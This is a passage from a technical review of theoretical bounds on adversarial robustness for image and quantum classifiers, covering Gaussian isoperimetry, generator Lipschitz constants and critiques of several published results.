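Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods. Adversarial training uses images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly changes an image in small steps to increase the classifier's error and then brings it back within the allowed distance. TRADES balances accuracy on the original images against stability under attack. LP-Certify trains a network to improve a provable guarantee of robustness. They used it only for digits because it did not scale well to the photographs. They measured robust accuracy with PGD.

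The table compares the published limits, which assume that the overall error rate applies to every class, with the limits for the same overall error rate without that assumption. The last column gives the best result of any training method at that distance.

| Data and perturbation size | Published limit | Limit for overall error | Best measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no perturbation | – | – | 98.3% |
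| Digits, η = 1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Digits, η = 2 | 97.8% | 98.1% | 83.5% |
| Digits, η = 3 | 97.2% | 97.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10, no perturbation | – | – | 83.4% |
| ImageNet10, η = 1 | 83.5% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10, η = 2 | 81.8% | 84.6% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10, η = 3 | 80.0% | 84.3% | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1.5% for digits and 15% for ImageNet10, slightly below the lowest error rates of the trained classifiers. They do not say which formula they used, but the one for errors in every class reproduces all six published limits to within 0.1 percentage points, with L = 11.0 for digits and L = 14.9 for ImageNet10.

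The formula for overall error does not apply to ImageNet10. Each class makes up only 10% of the data, so errors on 15% of the data cannot fit into one class. In the most favourable arrangement, the classifier mislabels all of one class and half of another. This gives the limits of 84.3% to 84.8% in the table, so the published limits are too strict when only a classifier's overall error rate is known. The difference between the two sets of limits is small compared with their distance from the measured accuracies.

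Most of each limit comes from the assumed error rate. A classifier that mislabels 15% of unperturbed images cannot have a robust accuracy above 85%, whatever the generator. At η = 3, the isoperimetric argument lowers this limit by another five points, while TRADES lost 56 points. The published formula would give a limit of 27.8% only if L were about 1.8, one eighth of the estimate.

The perturbation distance of 3 used in the experiment is about a tenth of the vector length of a typical colour photograph of this size. For digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, it is enough to change nine pixels from black to white, which could turn some 4s into 9s by closing the top. A classifier that recognised such a 9 would lose robust accuracy under PGD, because any change from the original label counts as a successful attack, but its error-region risk would not increase. Changes in the true label may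 therefore explain some of the gap between the limit and the measurements for digits.

The classifiers were also small by current standards, and the networks trained by adversarial training and TRADES had at most seven layers. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since improved considerably, so repeating the experiments with current methods would probably narrow the gap on ImageNet10.

### Attacks that stay within the distribution

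The large gap could mean that the bounds are too loose or that the classifiers are far from the best possible. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and colleagues measured robustness against attacks that use only generator outputs.

They had first shown that restricting the attacker this way does not change intrinsic robustness as they define it. For any classifier f, one can construct another that repeats f's errors on generator outputs but gives the true label everywhere else. The two have the same error rate. The new classifier has no errors outside the generator's range, so an attacker gains nothing by searching there. The new classifier's error-region risk therefore equals the in-distribution risk of f. This means that the in-distribution robust accuracy of any classifier with an error rate of at least α is a lower bound on intrinsic robustness.

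Fawzi and colleagues' theorem on nearest-output classification loses a factor of two in distance at the corresponding step. A classifier must change its prediction somewhere between two classes, and an attacker can reach that boundary sooner by stepping off the generator's range. Error-region risk ignores a boundary where the true label also changes, so the factor disappears. But the construction requires the true label of every point, so it proves that a classifier exists without showing how to build it.

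The attack searches for a latent vector whose image is close to the original but misclassified. It minimises the distance between the two images plus a weighted penalty for correct classification, and adjusts the weight by binary search. Zhang and colleagues counted only misclassified images within η of the original. For digits, the attack started from the generator output closest to the original, found by a separate search. For ImageNet10, this search often failed to get within η, so they started from the latent vector that had produced the original.

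They tested the classifiers after every five rounds of training. At every distance they tried, in-distribution robust accuracy was much higher than accuracy against unrestricted PGD. It was also closer to the theoretical limit, especially on ImageNet10. If the measurements are accurate, the true intrinsic robustness lies between the in-distribution accuracy and the limit, and existing classifiers are far below it.

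But the lower end of this range depends on an attack that may miss errors, which would make a classifier appear more robust within the distribution than it is. Zhang and colleagues describe the search as hard, sensitive to its starting point and liable to stop at poor solutions. The estimated limit may also be too low, so neither end of the range is certain.

Fawzi and colleagues found a similar pattern with DCGAN images. In both experiments, much of the vulnerability came from images that the generator would not produce.

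### The 2018 bound with a Lipschitz constant of 27

Zhang and colleagues also trained an unconditional GAN on MNIST. Using the same sampling procedure, they estimated its local Lipschitz constant at 27.01, about 2.5 times the highest estimate for a single digit. They had expected a higher constant because images of different digits vary more than images of the same digit. They reported that the 2018 bound is vacuous for this generator at perturbations smaller than 3, because it allows a robust accuracy above 100%.

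This is true of the balanced form of the 2018 bound. For a distance of 3, the latent step is 3/27.01, or 0.111, and the balanced form gives an upper bound of 125% on the share of points that keep their label. The bound stays above 100%, and is therefore uninformative, up to a distance of about 18. The corrected form for ten equal classes is also uninformative at a distance of 3, where it gives 110%.

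The exact form does give information. For ten equally frequent labels and a latent step of 0.111, the share of points within reach of another label is at least

10 · [Φ(1.282 + 0.111) − 0.9],

or about 18%. The corresponding shares for distances of 1 and 2 are 6% and 12%. At most 82% of the generated digits can therefore keep their label against every perturbation of size 3. The sampling procedure may have underestimated L here too. If the true value were twice as large, the guaranteed share at a distance of 3 would fall from 18% to 9%, but it would still not be zero.

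The limit of 82% is lower than the 97.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for ACGAN digits at the same distance, but this does not make the 2018 theorem better, because the two limits measure different things. The 2018 bound counts every change of prediction, including correct ones, and applies to perfect classifiers, whereas the bound for conditional generators counts only points near an error and depends on the assumed error rate of 1.5%. A perfect classifier of the unconditional GAN's digits would have zero error-region risk, but if it used the ten labels equally often, at least 18% of the digits would still be within a distance of 3 of an output with a different label.

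Both bounds apply to robust accuracy measured with PGD. An image survives PGD only if its prediction does not change, so the 2018 bound applies. It also survives only if the classifier mislabels no nearby image of the same class, so the bound for conditional generators applies too.

The two generators produce different data, however. Some of the 18% may be ambiguous images between two digits, like those Issenhuth and colleagues found near class boundaries, whose label can reasonably change. A conditional generator does not need to produce such images, so the limit of 82% does not carry over to the ACGAN digits on which Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers. They are right that those digits need a separate theorem.

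### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable for real images

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the inevitability of adversarial examples claimed by Fawzi and colleagues, among others, does not apply to real image distributions. Their theorem alone cannot establish this, because an upper limit of 80% on robust accuracy does not show that any classifier can reach 80%, and a stricter theorem could lower the limit. They are more cautious when they first discuss the gap, where they allow that robustness may have limits for reasons outside their theory.

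The in-distribution attacks provide some evidence that high robustness is possible, because a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the generator's range would be as robust as those measurements indicate. But the existence of a robust classifier is not surprising, since a classifier given the true label of every point could avoid errors. Learning a robust classifier from examples is the difficult part.

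*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that the two can come apart. For any size of training set, there is a family of data distributions with these properties:

- For each distribution, some classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%.
- A learning algorithm can always find a linear classifier with perfect accuracy on unperturbed data.
- Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

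In the construction, the sign of one coordinate always gives the correct label, so accurate classification is easy, but an attacker can change that sign. The signs of the other coordinates also determine the label, but through a mapping that differs between distributions and has too many entries to learn from the available data. This family of distributions is artificial and may not resemble photographs. Still, it shows that even a proof of high intrinsic robustness for real images would leave open whether anyone could train a robust classifier.

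The evidence also comes from generated images. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how closely ACGAN and BigGAN reproduce the real distributions, and their theorem has no term for the generator's error, such as the Wasserstein distance in the 2018 paper. Real photographs could vary within a class in ways that BigGAN does not reproduce, and the smallest constant L for an exact generator could be higher or lower than the estimate.

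The experiments support the narrower conclusion that, for these two generators and perturbations of up to 3, Gaussian isoperimetry and the estimated Lipschitz constants together do not explain why the tested classifiers were so easy to fool. This is compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, which implies very small adversarial perturbations only for generators much smoother than these.

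## Quantum classifiers of encoded images

The 2018 theorem applies to any data whose distances come from a norm, including the states of a quantum computer. Each added qubit doubles the dimension of a quantum computer's state space, and an early result suggested that the added dimensions make quantum classifiers exponentially easier to fool. Liao and colleagues used the theorem to argue that this need not happen when the states encode images.

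### States, measurements and trace distance

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ combines two basis states, and measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². A pure state of n qubits is a unit vector of N = 2ⁿ complex numbers.

A quantum classifier transforms its input state and then measures it, with one possible outcome for each label. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (Guan and Huang, 2026) defines the classifier's answer as the most probable outcome. Each run yields one outcome, so users estimate the probabilities by repeating the measurement on fresh copies of the state.

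The trace distance between two pure states φ and ψ is

T = √(1 − |⟨φ|ψ⟩|²),

where ⟨φ|ψ⟩ is their inner product. It ranges from 0 for identical states to 1 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. The probability of any measurement outcome differs by at most T between the two states. Liao and colleagues state their results in the trace norm, which is twice the trace distance.

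They encode each pixel of a grey-scale image in its own qubit. A pixel with brightness u, from 0 for black to 1 for white, becomes the state cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩, so an MNIST digit of 28 × 28 pixels needs 784 qubits. If two images differ by Δᵢ at pixel i, the trace distance between their states is

T = √(1 − ∏ᵢ cos²(πΔᵢ/2)).

Changing one pixel from black to white gives T = 1, even if every other pixel stays the same. Small changes also add up, so brightening all 784 pixels by 0.01 gives T = 0.42.

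The attacker in this setting alters the quantum state on its way to the classifier. Altering the image before it is encoded is an ordinary attack, and the 2018 theorem applies to it directly.

### Haar-random states

The early result, in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations* (Liu and Wittek, 2019), is for Haar-random states, which are drawn uniformly from all pure states. Applying a random unitary matrix U, the quantum equivalent of a rotation, to a fixed starting state produces such a state. Liu and Wittek used the concentration of measure among these matrices to bound error-region risk.

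Liao and colleagues proved a version for prediction-change risk, which requires no true labels. Suppose that no label has a probability above 1 − p, and that at least a share s of the matrices keep their label against every perturbation of Euclidean size ε. Then

ε ≤ (2/√N) · [√ln(2√2/p) + √ln(2√2/s)].

With two equally likely labels, at least half of the matrices therefore lie within 5.3/√N of one with a different label.

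Both papers then convert this limit on matrices into a limit on states, and conclude that the tolerable trace distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, or 2⁻ⁿ. The conversion is wrong because it assumes that ‖U − V‖² ≥ 2N(1 − |⟨φ|ψ⟩|) for any two matrices U and V that turn the starting state into φ and ψ. For a counterexample, let U change nothing, and let V swap the starting state with one other basis state, reversing one sign. Then φ and ψ have inner product 0, so ‖U − V‖² should be at least 2N, but it equals 4.

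The inequality ‖U − V‖ ≥ T does hold, and it gives a limit of 5.3/√N, which shrinks as 2^(−n/2). The decline is still exponential, but it takes twice as many qubits to reach a given small distance.

Gaussian isoperimetry gives the same rate with a better constant. A Haar-random state is a vector of 2N independent Gaussian numbers divided by its length, which is about √(2N). The generator that produces it therefore shrinks nearly every latent step by a factor of about √(2N). With two equally likely labels, half of the states lie within about 0.674/√(2N), or 0.48 · 2^(−n/2), of a differently labelled state.

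The published rate of 2⁻ⁿ cannot be proved, because there is a counterexample: a classifier that labels states by whether the magnitude of their first coordinate is above its median. For large n, half of all states are more than 0.32 · 2^(−n/2) from this classifier's boundary, and that distance shrinks more slowly than 2⁻ⁿ.

For 20 qubits, 0.48 · 2^(−n/2) is about 0.0005. Half the states then have label probabilities within 0.0005 of a tie, and a user would need around a million runs to find out which label is more likely. Liu and Wittek also calculated that the number of copies needed to check a delivered state for tampering grows as N⁴. With the corrected limit, it grows as N², which is still exponential in the number of qubits.

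Liao and colleagues mainly object that real tasks do not involve Haar-random states. A Haar-random state has probability zero of being an encoded image. If a classifier has a separate label for states that encode no image, that label has probability 1 and the theorem gives no limit. If it instead divides all states into two halves, with images of 0 in one and images of 1 in the other, the theorem applies, but it describes the distance from a typical random state to the boundary, which may be quite different from the distance for an image.

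### From latent vectors to encoded images

Liao and colleagues instead assume that a smooth generator g₁ maps a Gaussian latent vector to an image, which the encoding maps to a quantum state. To apply the 2018 theorem, they need a modulus of continuity for the composition of these two maps.

Let ω₁(t) be the largest total change in pixel values, added up without regard to sign, that a latent step of length t can cause. For a given total, the trace distance is smallest when the change is spread evenly over all n pixels, because a product of cosines is largest when the angles are equal. In trace distance, their proof therefore gives

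ω(t) ≥ √(1 − cos²ⁿ(πω₁(t)/2n))

for the combined modulus ω. When n is large, the right-hand side is about πω₁(t)/(2√n).

The isoperimetric inequality gives the latent distance t. If no label has a probability above ½, the balanced form of the 2018 bound guarantees that at least a fraction 1 − γ of the states lie within ω(√ln(π/2γ²)) of an encoded image with a different label. For half of the states, this means a latent step of at most 1.36, which the exact form of the bound reduces to 0.674.

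If ω₁ stays constant as n grows, the expression for evenly spread changes falls as 1/√n, the rate that Liao and colleagues report for encoded MNIST images. The table compares this rate with the corrected one for Haar-random states. Each entry is a distance within which half of the states have a neighbour with the other label, when the two labels are equally likely. For the images, the calculation assumes that a latent step of 0.674 changes the pixel values by at most 1 in total and that this change is always spread evenly.

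| Number of qubits n | Haar-random states | Encoded images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.16 |
| 784 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.056 |

Both columns refer to the same space of 2ⁿ dimensions. They differ because a latent step moves the state a different distance in each case. For Haar-random states, the generator's effective Lipschitz constant is about 1/√(2N), which shrinks exponentially with n. For images, the constant depends on the image generator and the encoding. A classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on the distribution of the states as well as the size of the space.

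*Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings* (2022) analyses a different distribution, of states produced by rotating each qubit separately and at random. According to the paper, an attacker needs to change only a fraction of the qubits of order 1/√n. This limit is measured in altered qubits, so it is not directly comparable with the trace distances above.

### What the 1/√n rate assumes

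The theorem needs an upper bound on ω, but Liao and colleagues' formula is a lower bound. If ω₁ is constant, the formula shows that the theorem's limit on robustness cannot fall faster than 1/√n, but not that the limit falls at all. Their introduction describes the robustness as O(1/√n), which would mean it is at most of that order. Elsewhere they correctly give the limit as Ω(1/√n), or at least of that order.

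An upper bound on ω follows from the other extreme. For a given Euclidean distance between two images, the trace distance is largest when the whole change falls on one pixel. If g₁ has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, then

ω(t) ≤ sin(πLt/2)

as long as Lt is at most 1. For longer steps, the only limit is the maximum trace distance of 1. This formula does not contain n, so it yields the 1/√n rate only if L itself falls as 1/√n. That happens when the total pixel change stays constant and is always spread evenly.

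There is little reason to expect the total pixel change to stay constant for images at higher resolution. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels raises n from 784 to 3,136 and quadruples the total pixel change needed for the same change to the picture. In the example from the table, the trace distance then doubles from 0.056 to 0.112, whereas it would halve to 0.028 if the total stayed constant.

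Liao and colleagues note that their rate comes from the encoding and ask whether another encoding might do better. One alternative is amplitude encoding, which rescales the vector of pixel values to length 1 and stores its entries as the coordinates of a single state. Enlarging a picture to four times as many pixels adds only two qubits and leaves every trace distance unchanged.

For actual MNIST generators, the limit may be too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated a Lipschitz constant of 27 for their unconditional GAN. If the GAN's pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the classifier uses ten labels equally often, the upper bound on ω guarantees only that about 3% of encoded digits lie within a trace distance of 0.71 of a boundary. The guaranteed percentage is lower if the true Lipschitz constant is above 27.

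### Upper limits and guarantees of robustness

Liao and colleagues take the slow decline as a sign that "a quantum classifier can be robust to attacks on high dimensional quantum states", and write that their analysis offers quantum machine learning some relief from adversarial attacks. The theorem does not support either claim, because it gives only an upper bound on robustness. A classifier that divides the latent space like a checkerboard also satisfies the theorem, even though nearly all its inputs lie very close to a boundary.

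Liao and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they write that an exponential increase in vulnerability is not guaranteed. This is correct for the distribution they study. They also acknowledge that the actual robustness could be smaller than their limit.

They give a positive guarantee only for a modified classifier. Finding the encoded image nearest to an arbitrary state appears intractable, so they propose one that measures each qubit separately, fits pixel values to the results and classifies the fitted image. This ensures some unconstrained robustness, but the guarantee weakens as n grows. With 784 qubits, if an input's in-distribution trace distance is 0.5, the guaranteed lower bound on its unconstrained distance is less than 0.0001.

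### Experiments with trained quantum classifiers

Liao and colleagues did not compare their limit with trained quantum classifiers, leaving that for future work. Later experiments have mostly tested other limits, which apply to one input at a time and assume nothing about the data distribution.

One such limit uses the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities p₁ and p₂, an attacker must change the input enough to make them equal. For pure states, this requires a trace distance T with T² ≥ ½(√p₁ − √p₂)². With probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, no state within a trace distance of about 0.45 can have the other label. Unlike the 2018 theorem, this result guarantees a minimum robustness.

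*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this minimum with attacks on two 20-qubit classifiers. One distinguished handwritten letters Q and T, and the other distinguished two kinds of quantum state. For ten inputs per task, the attacks changed the label at an average infidelity (T² for pure states) only about 0.003 above the guaranteed minimum.

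This close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team calculated the infidelity from the output qubit alone. Transforming two states and discarding qubits can make them more alike but never less, so the attacked 20-qubit inputs may have been further from the originals than the measurements indicate.

In the same experiment, the quantum classifiers had a robustness score more than 64 times that of a comparable classical network. The team attributes this difference to hardware noise. The score measures how strongly an attack changes the classifier's confidence. In the team's noise model, noise shrinks the difference between the two label probabilities by a constant factor, without changing which one is larger. The label therefore flips at the same perturbation as it would without noise, so a higher score does not imply a greater distance to the decision boundary.

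Guan and Huang estimate a lower and an upper limit for each input from measurement results, without access to the classifier's internal circuit. They tested two 8-qubit networks on IBM hardware, and the lower estimate was below the upper one for every input. If the attacker can send only encoded images, the lower limit remains valid, but the upper limit may not, because it can depend on a state that encodes no image.

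A simulation provides a rough comparison with the limit for Haar-random states. In *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, Gong and Deng (2021) trained eight classifiers on MNIST digits reduced to 16 × 16 pixels and amplitude-encoded in 8 qubits. They found altered digits that all eight misclassified and that had a fidelity of about 96% with the originals. This corresponds to a trace distance of 0.20 or 0.28, depending on which of two common definitions of fidelity they used.

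For Haar-random states of 8 qubits and two equally likely labels, half of the states lie within about 0.03 of a boundary. The altered digits were at least six times that distance from the originals. But an attack on a single classifier might have needed a much smaller change, so the result does not show how robust each classifier was.

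## Separated clusters and the Lipschitz constant they require

The 2018 theorem also implies that if some classifier has few data points near its boundary, every exact generator of those data must have a large Lipschitz constant. For example, the robustness of the MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 implied a constant of at least 6.6. Data in well-separated clusters require far larger constants, because a flat boundary halfway between two clusters has almost no data near it.

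### A minimum for the Lipschitz constant

Salmona and colleagues proved this in a general form. Let A be any set of data points, and let p be its probability under a generator g with Lipschitz constant L. The latent vectors that g maps into A also have probability p. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, enlarging this latent set by r/L raises its probability to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L). Since g maps every vector in the enlarged set to a point within r of A,

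P(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/L).

Now subtract p from both sides, divide by r and let r shrink to zero. The left-hand side becomes the probability per unit of thickness in a very thin layer around A. Writing b for this boundary density gives

L ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / b,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. If A contains half the data, the numerator is φ(0), or about 0.4. The less data there is along the edge of A, the larger L must be.

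The principle is older than generative models. *Mass transportation and contractions* (2011) describes it for maps that never increase distances, which cannot make it easier to enclose a given probability within a small boundary.

### Two Gaussian clusters

Suppose the data form two equally likely Gaussian clusters. Each has standard deviation σ in every direction, and their means are a distance D apart. Let A be the half-space on one side of the midplane, the flat boundary halfway between the means. The midplane is D/2 from both means, so the boundary density is

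b = exp(−D²/8σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

and the inequality becomes

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/8σ²).

For clusters of unequal size, Salmona and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by exp(−Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2), where λ is the share of data in one cluster. With shares of 10% and 90%, the minimum Lipschitz constant falls to 44% of its value for equal clusters.

When D = 8σ, the exponent is 8 and L must be at least 2,981σ. For two equally likely labels, the 2018 theorem places half of the data within 0.674L of a boundary, which here is at least 2,010σ. If the classifier's boundary is the midplane, the median distance to it is only 4σ, so the theorem's bound is true but too loose to be informative, at about 500 times the actual distance or more.

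The table repeats the calculation for other separations. The second column gives the share of data that the midplane classifier mislabels, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve.

| Distance between means | Lowest error rate | Minimum L | 2018 limit on median distance | Median distance to midplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 16% | 1.65σ | 1.11σ | 1.05σ |
| 4σ | 2.3% | 7.4σ | 5.0σ | 2.0σ |
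| 6σ | 0.13% | 90σ | 61σ | 3.0σ |
| 8σ | 0.003% | 2,981σ | 2,010σ | 4.0σ |
| 10σ | 0.00003% | 268,000σ | 181,000σ | 5.0σ |

The limit is close to the actual distance only when the clusters overlap so much that even the best classifier makes many errors.

A better generator would not lower these limits further, and the minimum values of L in the table are attainable. Salmona and colleagues show that in one dimension the smoothest generator preserves order, mapping each percentile of the latent distribution to the same percentile of the data. For the two clusters, this generator stretches distances most at the midpoint, by a factor of exactly the minimum L. In more dimensions, one can apply it to the first latent coordinate and multiply the others by σ.

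If the clusters are not round but have the same shape, the argument still works for their projection onto any line, with D and σ measured along that line. Clusters elongated towards each other therefore require a smaller L.

Round clusters of images can require a very large Lipschitz constant L. Suppose each cluster consists of copies of one picture with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15 added to every pixel, and the two pictures differ in 25 pixels that are black in one and white in the other. Then the distance D between the pictures is 5, about 33 times σ, and L must be more than 10⁵⁹. Salmona and colleagues note that the number of pixels does not appear in their inequality, but that the distances between clusters, and therefore L, probably grow with it.

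### Jumps and exceptions

The Lipschitz constant L is the generator's slope at its steepest point. For D = 8σ, the order-preserving generator is extremely steep only for a narrow range of latent values near zero. A latent step of 0.674 from the midpoint moves the output by 4σ, while the bound from L is 2,010σ. The modulus of continuity ω accounts for this because it bounds the output change separately for each step size.

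The next table compares the actual shares of data near a boundary for the midplane classifier with the shares the theorem guarantees, computed first with L and then with this generator's exact ω.

| Distance | Guaranteed by L | Guaranteed by exact ω | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.027% | 0.046% | 0.13% |
| 2σ | 0.054% | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 4σ | 0.11% | 4.5% | 50% |
| 6.7σ | 0.18% | 50% | 99.7% |

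The exact modulus lowers the limit on the median distance from 2,010σ to 6.7σ. But 6.7σ is 84% of the distance between the two means, so a perturbation of this size amounts to crossing from one cluster to the other. A simpler modulus with a jump, ω(t) = 5.2σ + 2.3σt, gives nearly the same limit on the median but no information about distances below 5.2σ.

No refinement of the bound could prove that small perturbations fool every classifier on these data. A bound that holds for every classifier must also hold for the midplane classifier, so it cannot guarantee more than the last column shows. This also applies to bounds that use the probabilistic modulus.

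If the clusters are completely separate, no Lipschitz generator can reproduce them. A surface drawn through the gap has boundary density b = 0, so L would have to be infinite. Fawzi and colleagues allow ω to include a jump, but their theorem then gives no information at distances smaller than the width of the gap. Using a separate smooth generator for each class avoids the jump, but the bound then applies only to classifiers that make errors.

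### What a smoother generator produces

A generator with a smaller L can still be trained on clustered data, but its outputs will not follow the same distribution. Salmona and colleagues measured the difference by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. For two equally likely clusters with a gap of width w, they proved that this distance is at least

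Φ(w/2L) − ½.

If w = L, the distance is at least 19%. If the larger cluster contains a share λ ≥ ½ of the data, the lower bound becomes Φ(w/(2L) + Φ⁻¹(λ)) − λ.

Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. For two equally likely clusters, using the whole width w of the gap in one step gives a tighter bound. Suppose the generator gives one cluster at least its correct probability of ½. The latent vectors that map to the other cluster are at least w/L away from those that map to the first, so their probability is at most 1 − Φ(w/L). The second cluster therefore falls short of ½ by at least Φ(w/L) − ½, or 34% for w = L. If both clusters receive less than ½, the total missing probability is at least as large. A generator can achieve this value when each cluster is a single point.

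The generator can make up this error in two ways: it can neglect one of the clusters, or it can produce outputs that belong to neither. If it visits both clusters equally often, at least

2Φ(w/2L) − 1

of its outputs lie outside both, which is 38% for w = L.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, proved a similar result about precision, the share of a generator's outputs that could be real data. For w = L, their formula limits precision to 64%, slightly above the 62% from the calculation here. They also showed that precision falls towards zero as the number of equally likely clusters grows, if the gaps and L stay the same.

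If a classifier labels every point by its nearest cluster, a point inside a cluster is at least w/2 from any point with a different label. Every output closer than that to a different label therefore lies outside the clusters. The exact form of the 2018 theorem, applied at a latent distance of w/2L, gives a lower bound on the share of such outputs. When w = L and the generator produces each label equally often, at least 63% of outputs lie outside ten equally likely clusters, and at least 83% lie outside 1,000.

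Gaussian clusters with D = 8σ have no empty gap between them, but the effect is similar. If L is only 10σ and half of the generator's outputs fall on each side of the midplane, at least 16% of the outputs lie within 2σ of it, compared with 2.3% of the real data. A classifier that is robust on the real data can therefore appear much more vulnerable on the generator's outputs.

Tanielian and colleagues suggest discarding latent vectors at which the generator's Jacobian matrix is large, since these tend to produce the outputs between clusters. This can improve precision without retraining. But it also removes latent vectors near the boundaries, so the remaining vectors no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, and the 2018 bound does not apply to the images they produce.

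#### The best arrangement in latent space

Tanielian and colleagues expected their result for many clusters to be loose because they knew of no theorem describing the best way to divide the latent space into three or more regions. Issenhuth and colleagues later used such a theorem, by Milman and Neeman. They considered m ≤ d + 1 equally likely spherical clusters whose centres are roughly the same distance apart. For sufficiently large L, some generator that divides the latent space into a simplicial cluster has precision as close as desired to the maximum.

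They also give a limit on precision that is easier to calculate,

1 − e^(−3/2) · (D/L) · √(ln m),

where D is now the smallest distance between two centres. For ten very small clusters with D = L/10, it implies that at least 3.4% of outputs lie outside the clusters. The exact form of the 2018 theorem gives 8.5%, so it is stronger in this example. The main contribution of Issenhuth and colleagues' result is to identify an arrangement that is nearly optimal.

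### A face between two people

The anonymous reviewer who questioned Fawzi and colleagues' conclusions about dimension also raised the problem of outputs between classes. The reviewer imagined a face generator and two latent vectors that produce the faces of two real people. A blend of the two vectors should produce a plausible face that a classifier could easily assign to either person. The reviewer suspected that so many points lie near the boundary in the theorem because a smooth generator often produces such ambiguous faces. Data containing only existing people would not come from a smooth generator, and a classifier would not need to handle the blends.

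In high dimensions, it is misleading to argue, as the reviewer did, that blends are especially probable because a Gaussian distribution is densest at the origin. With d = 100, the midpoint of two typical latent vectors has a length of about 7, and fewer than one random vector in 10,000 is that short. But rescaling the midpoint to a length of 10 gives a typical latent vector that may still produce an ambiguous face. The isoperimetric inequality also supports the reviewer's broader point, because if a classifier assigns half of all generated faces to each person, at least half of the latent vectors lie within 0.674 of its boundary.

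In the final comments, the reviewer compared the theorem to classical limits on accuracy for overlapping classes, where even the best classifier makes errors. The two Gaussian clusters support this comparison, since the theorem's bound was close to the actual distance only at a separation of 2σ. The reviewer distinguished such overlap from neural networks' sensitivity to small changes even when their training data form separate clusters.

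In the published paper, Fawzi and colleagues defend smoothness as desirable in generators. Researchers often demonstrate it by generating images along a straight path in latent space and checking that the content changes gradually. They take this as a sign that the generator has learned meaningful features rather than memorised pictures.

This is a good argument for building smooth generators, but it does not establish that real data are smooth in the same sense. A gradual path from one person's face to another's passes through faces that may belong to nobody. A classifier that separates smiling from neutral faces has to handle intermediate cases, because people smile to every degree, but a classifier that distinguishes two particular people does not. For the second task, the theorem may mostly describe images that never occur.

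### Whether image classes form separate clusters

Salmona and colleagues regard it as an open question whether natural images form separate clusters. They suggest that the success of GANs and VAEs on datasets such as CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, may indicate that those images do not form well-separated clusters. This inference is tentative because a generator can produce convincing pictures while omitting part of the data or placing some outputs between clusters.

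Issenhuth and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that data with several classes forms separate clusters. To test this, they extracted image features with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and grouped the features with k-means. A linear classifier then separated the groups with 98.1% accuracy on MNIST, 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 92.7% on STL10, another photograph dataset.

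These accuracies are weak evidence for gaps. The k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, so the boundaries between its groups are always flat, and a linear classifier could separate the groups even if the data were a single Gaussian cloud. Distances between CLIP features also differ from distances between pixel values, so a gap in one space may not correspond to a gap of similar size in the other.

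The answer may also depend on the distance considered. If a few unusual images connect two classes, the set of possible images has no gap, but the boundary density can still be very low. The minimum L depends on this density, so it can be very large even for connected data.

### Strongly log-concave data

A theorem guarantees a smooth generator for some distributions. A probability density is strongly log-concave if, for some positive κ, the second derivative of its logarithm is at most −κ in every direction. A Gaussian with standard deviation s satisfies this with κ = 1/s². Any strongly log-concave density has a single peak and falls away from it at least as quickly as a Gaussian with the same κ.

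Caffarelli proved that such a distribution is the push-forward of a standard Gaussian under a map with Lipschitz constant at most 1/√κ, as *An entropic generalization of Caffarelli's contraction theorem via covariance inequalities* (2022) recounts. The map is the optimal transport map, which turns the Gaussian into the other distribution with the smallest average squared movement. Fathi, Gozlan and Prodhomme (2019), in *A proof of the Caffarelli contraction theorem via entropic regularization*, note that the theorem extends Gaussian isoperimetry to these distributions.

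The 2018 bound therefore applies to strongly log-concave data without a trained generator. With two equally likely labels, half of the data lie within 0.674/√κ of a differently labelled point. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s in 3,072 dimensions, this distance is 0.674s, or about 1.2% of the length of a typical data point. The theorem does imply very small perturbations here, but the data have no separate classes.

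*The Brownian transport map* (Mikulincer and Shenfeld, 2021) extended such guarantees to more distributions. Its map starts from a random Brownian path, which behaves like a Gaussian vector with infinitely many coordinates. The infinite dimension does not weaken the bound, because the isoperimetric inequality does not depend on dimension. For a log-concave distribution confined to a region of diameter S, such as the uniform distribution on a convex body, the map's Lipschitz constant is at most about 1.02S.

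They also cover mixtures of any number of Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1. If all the means lie in a region of diameter R, the constant is at most

√(e^(R²/2) − 1) · √2/R.

Gaussian mixtures are therefore Lipschitz images of Gaussian noise, even when their clusters are far apart. For R = 8, the general upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is about 1.6 million. The minimum for two equal clusters at that distance is 2,981, so the bound is far from tight here, but the constant must still grow exponentially with R.

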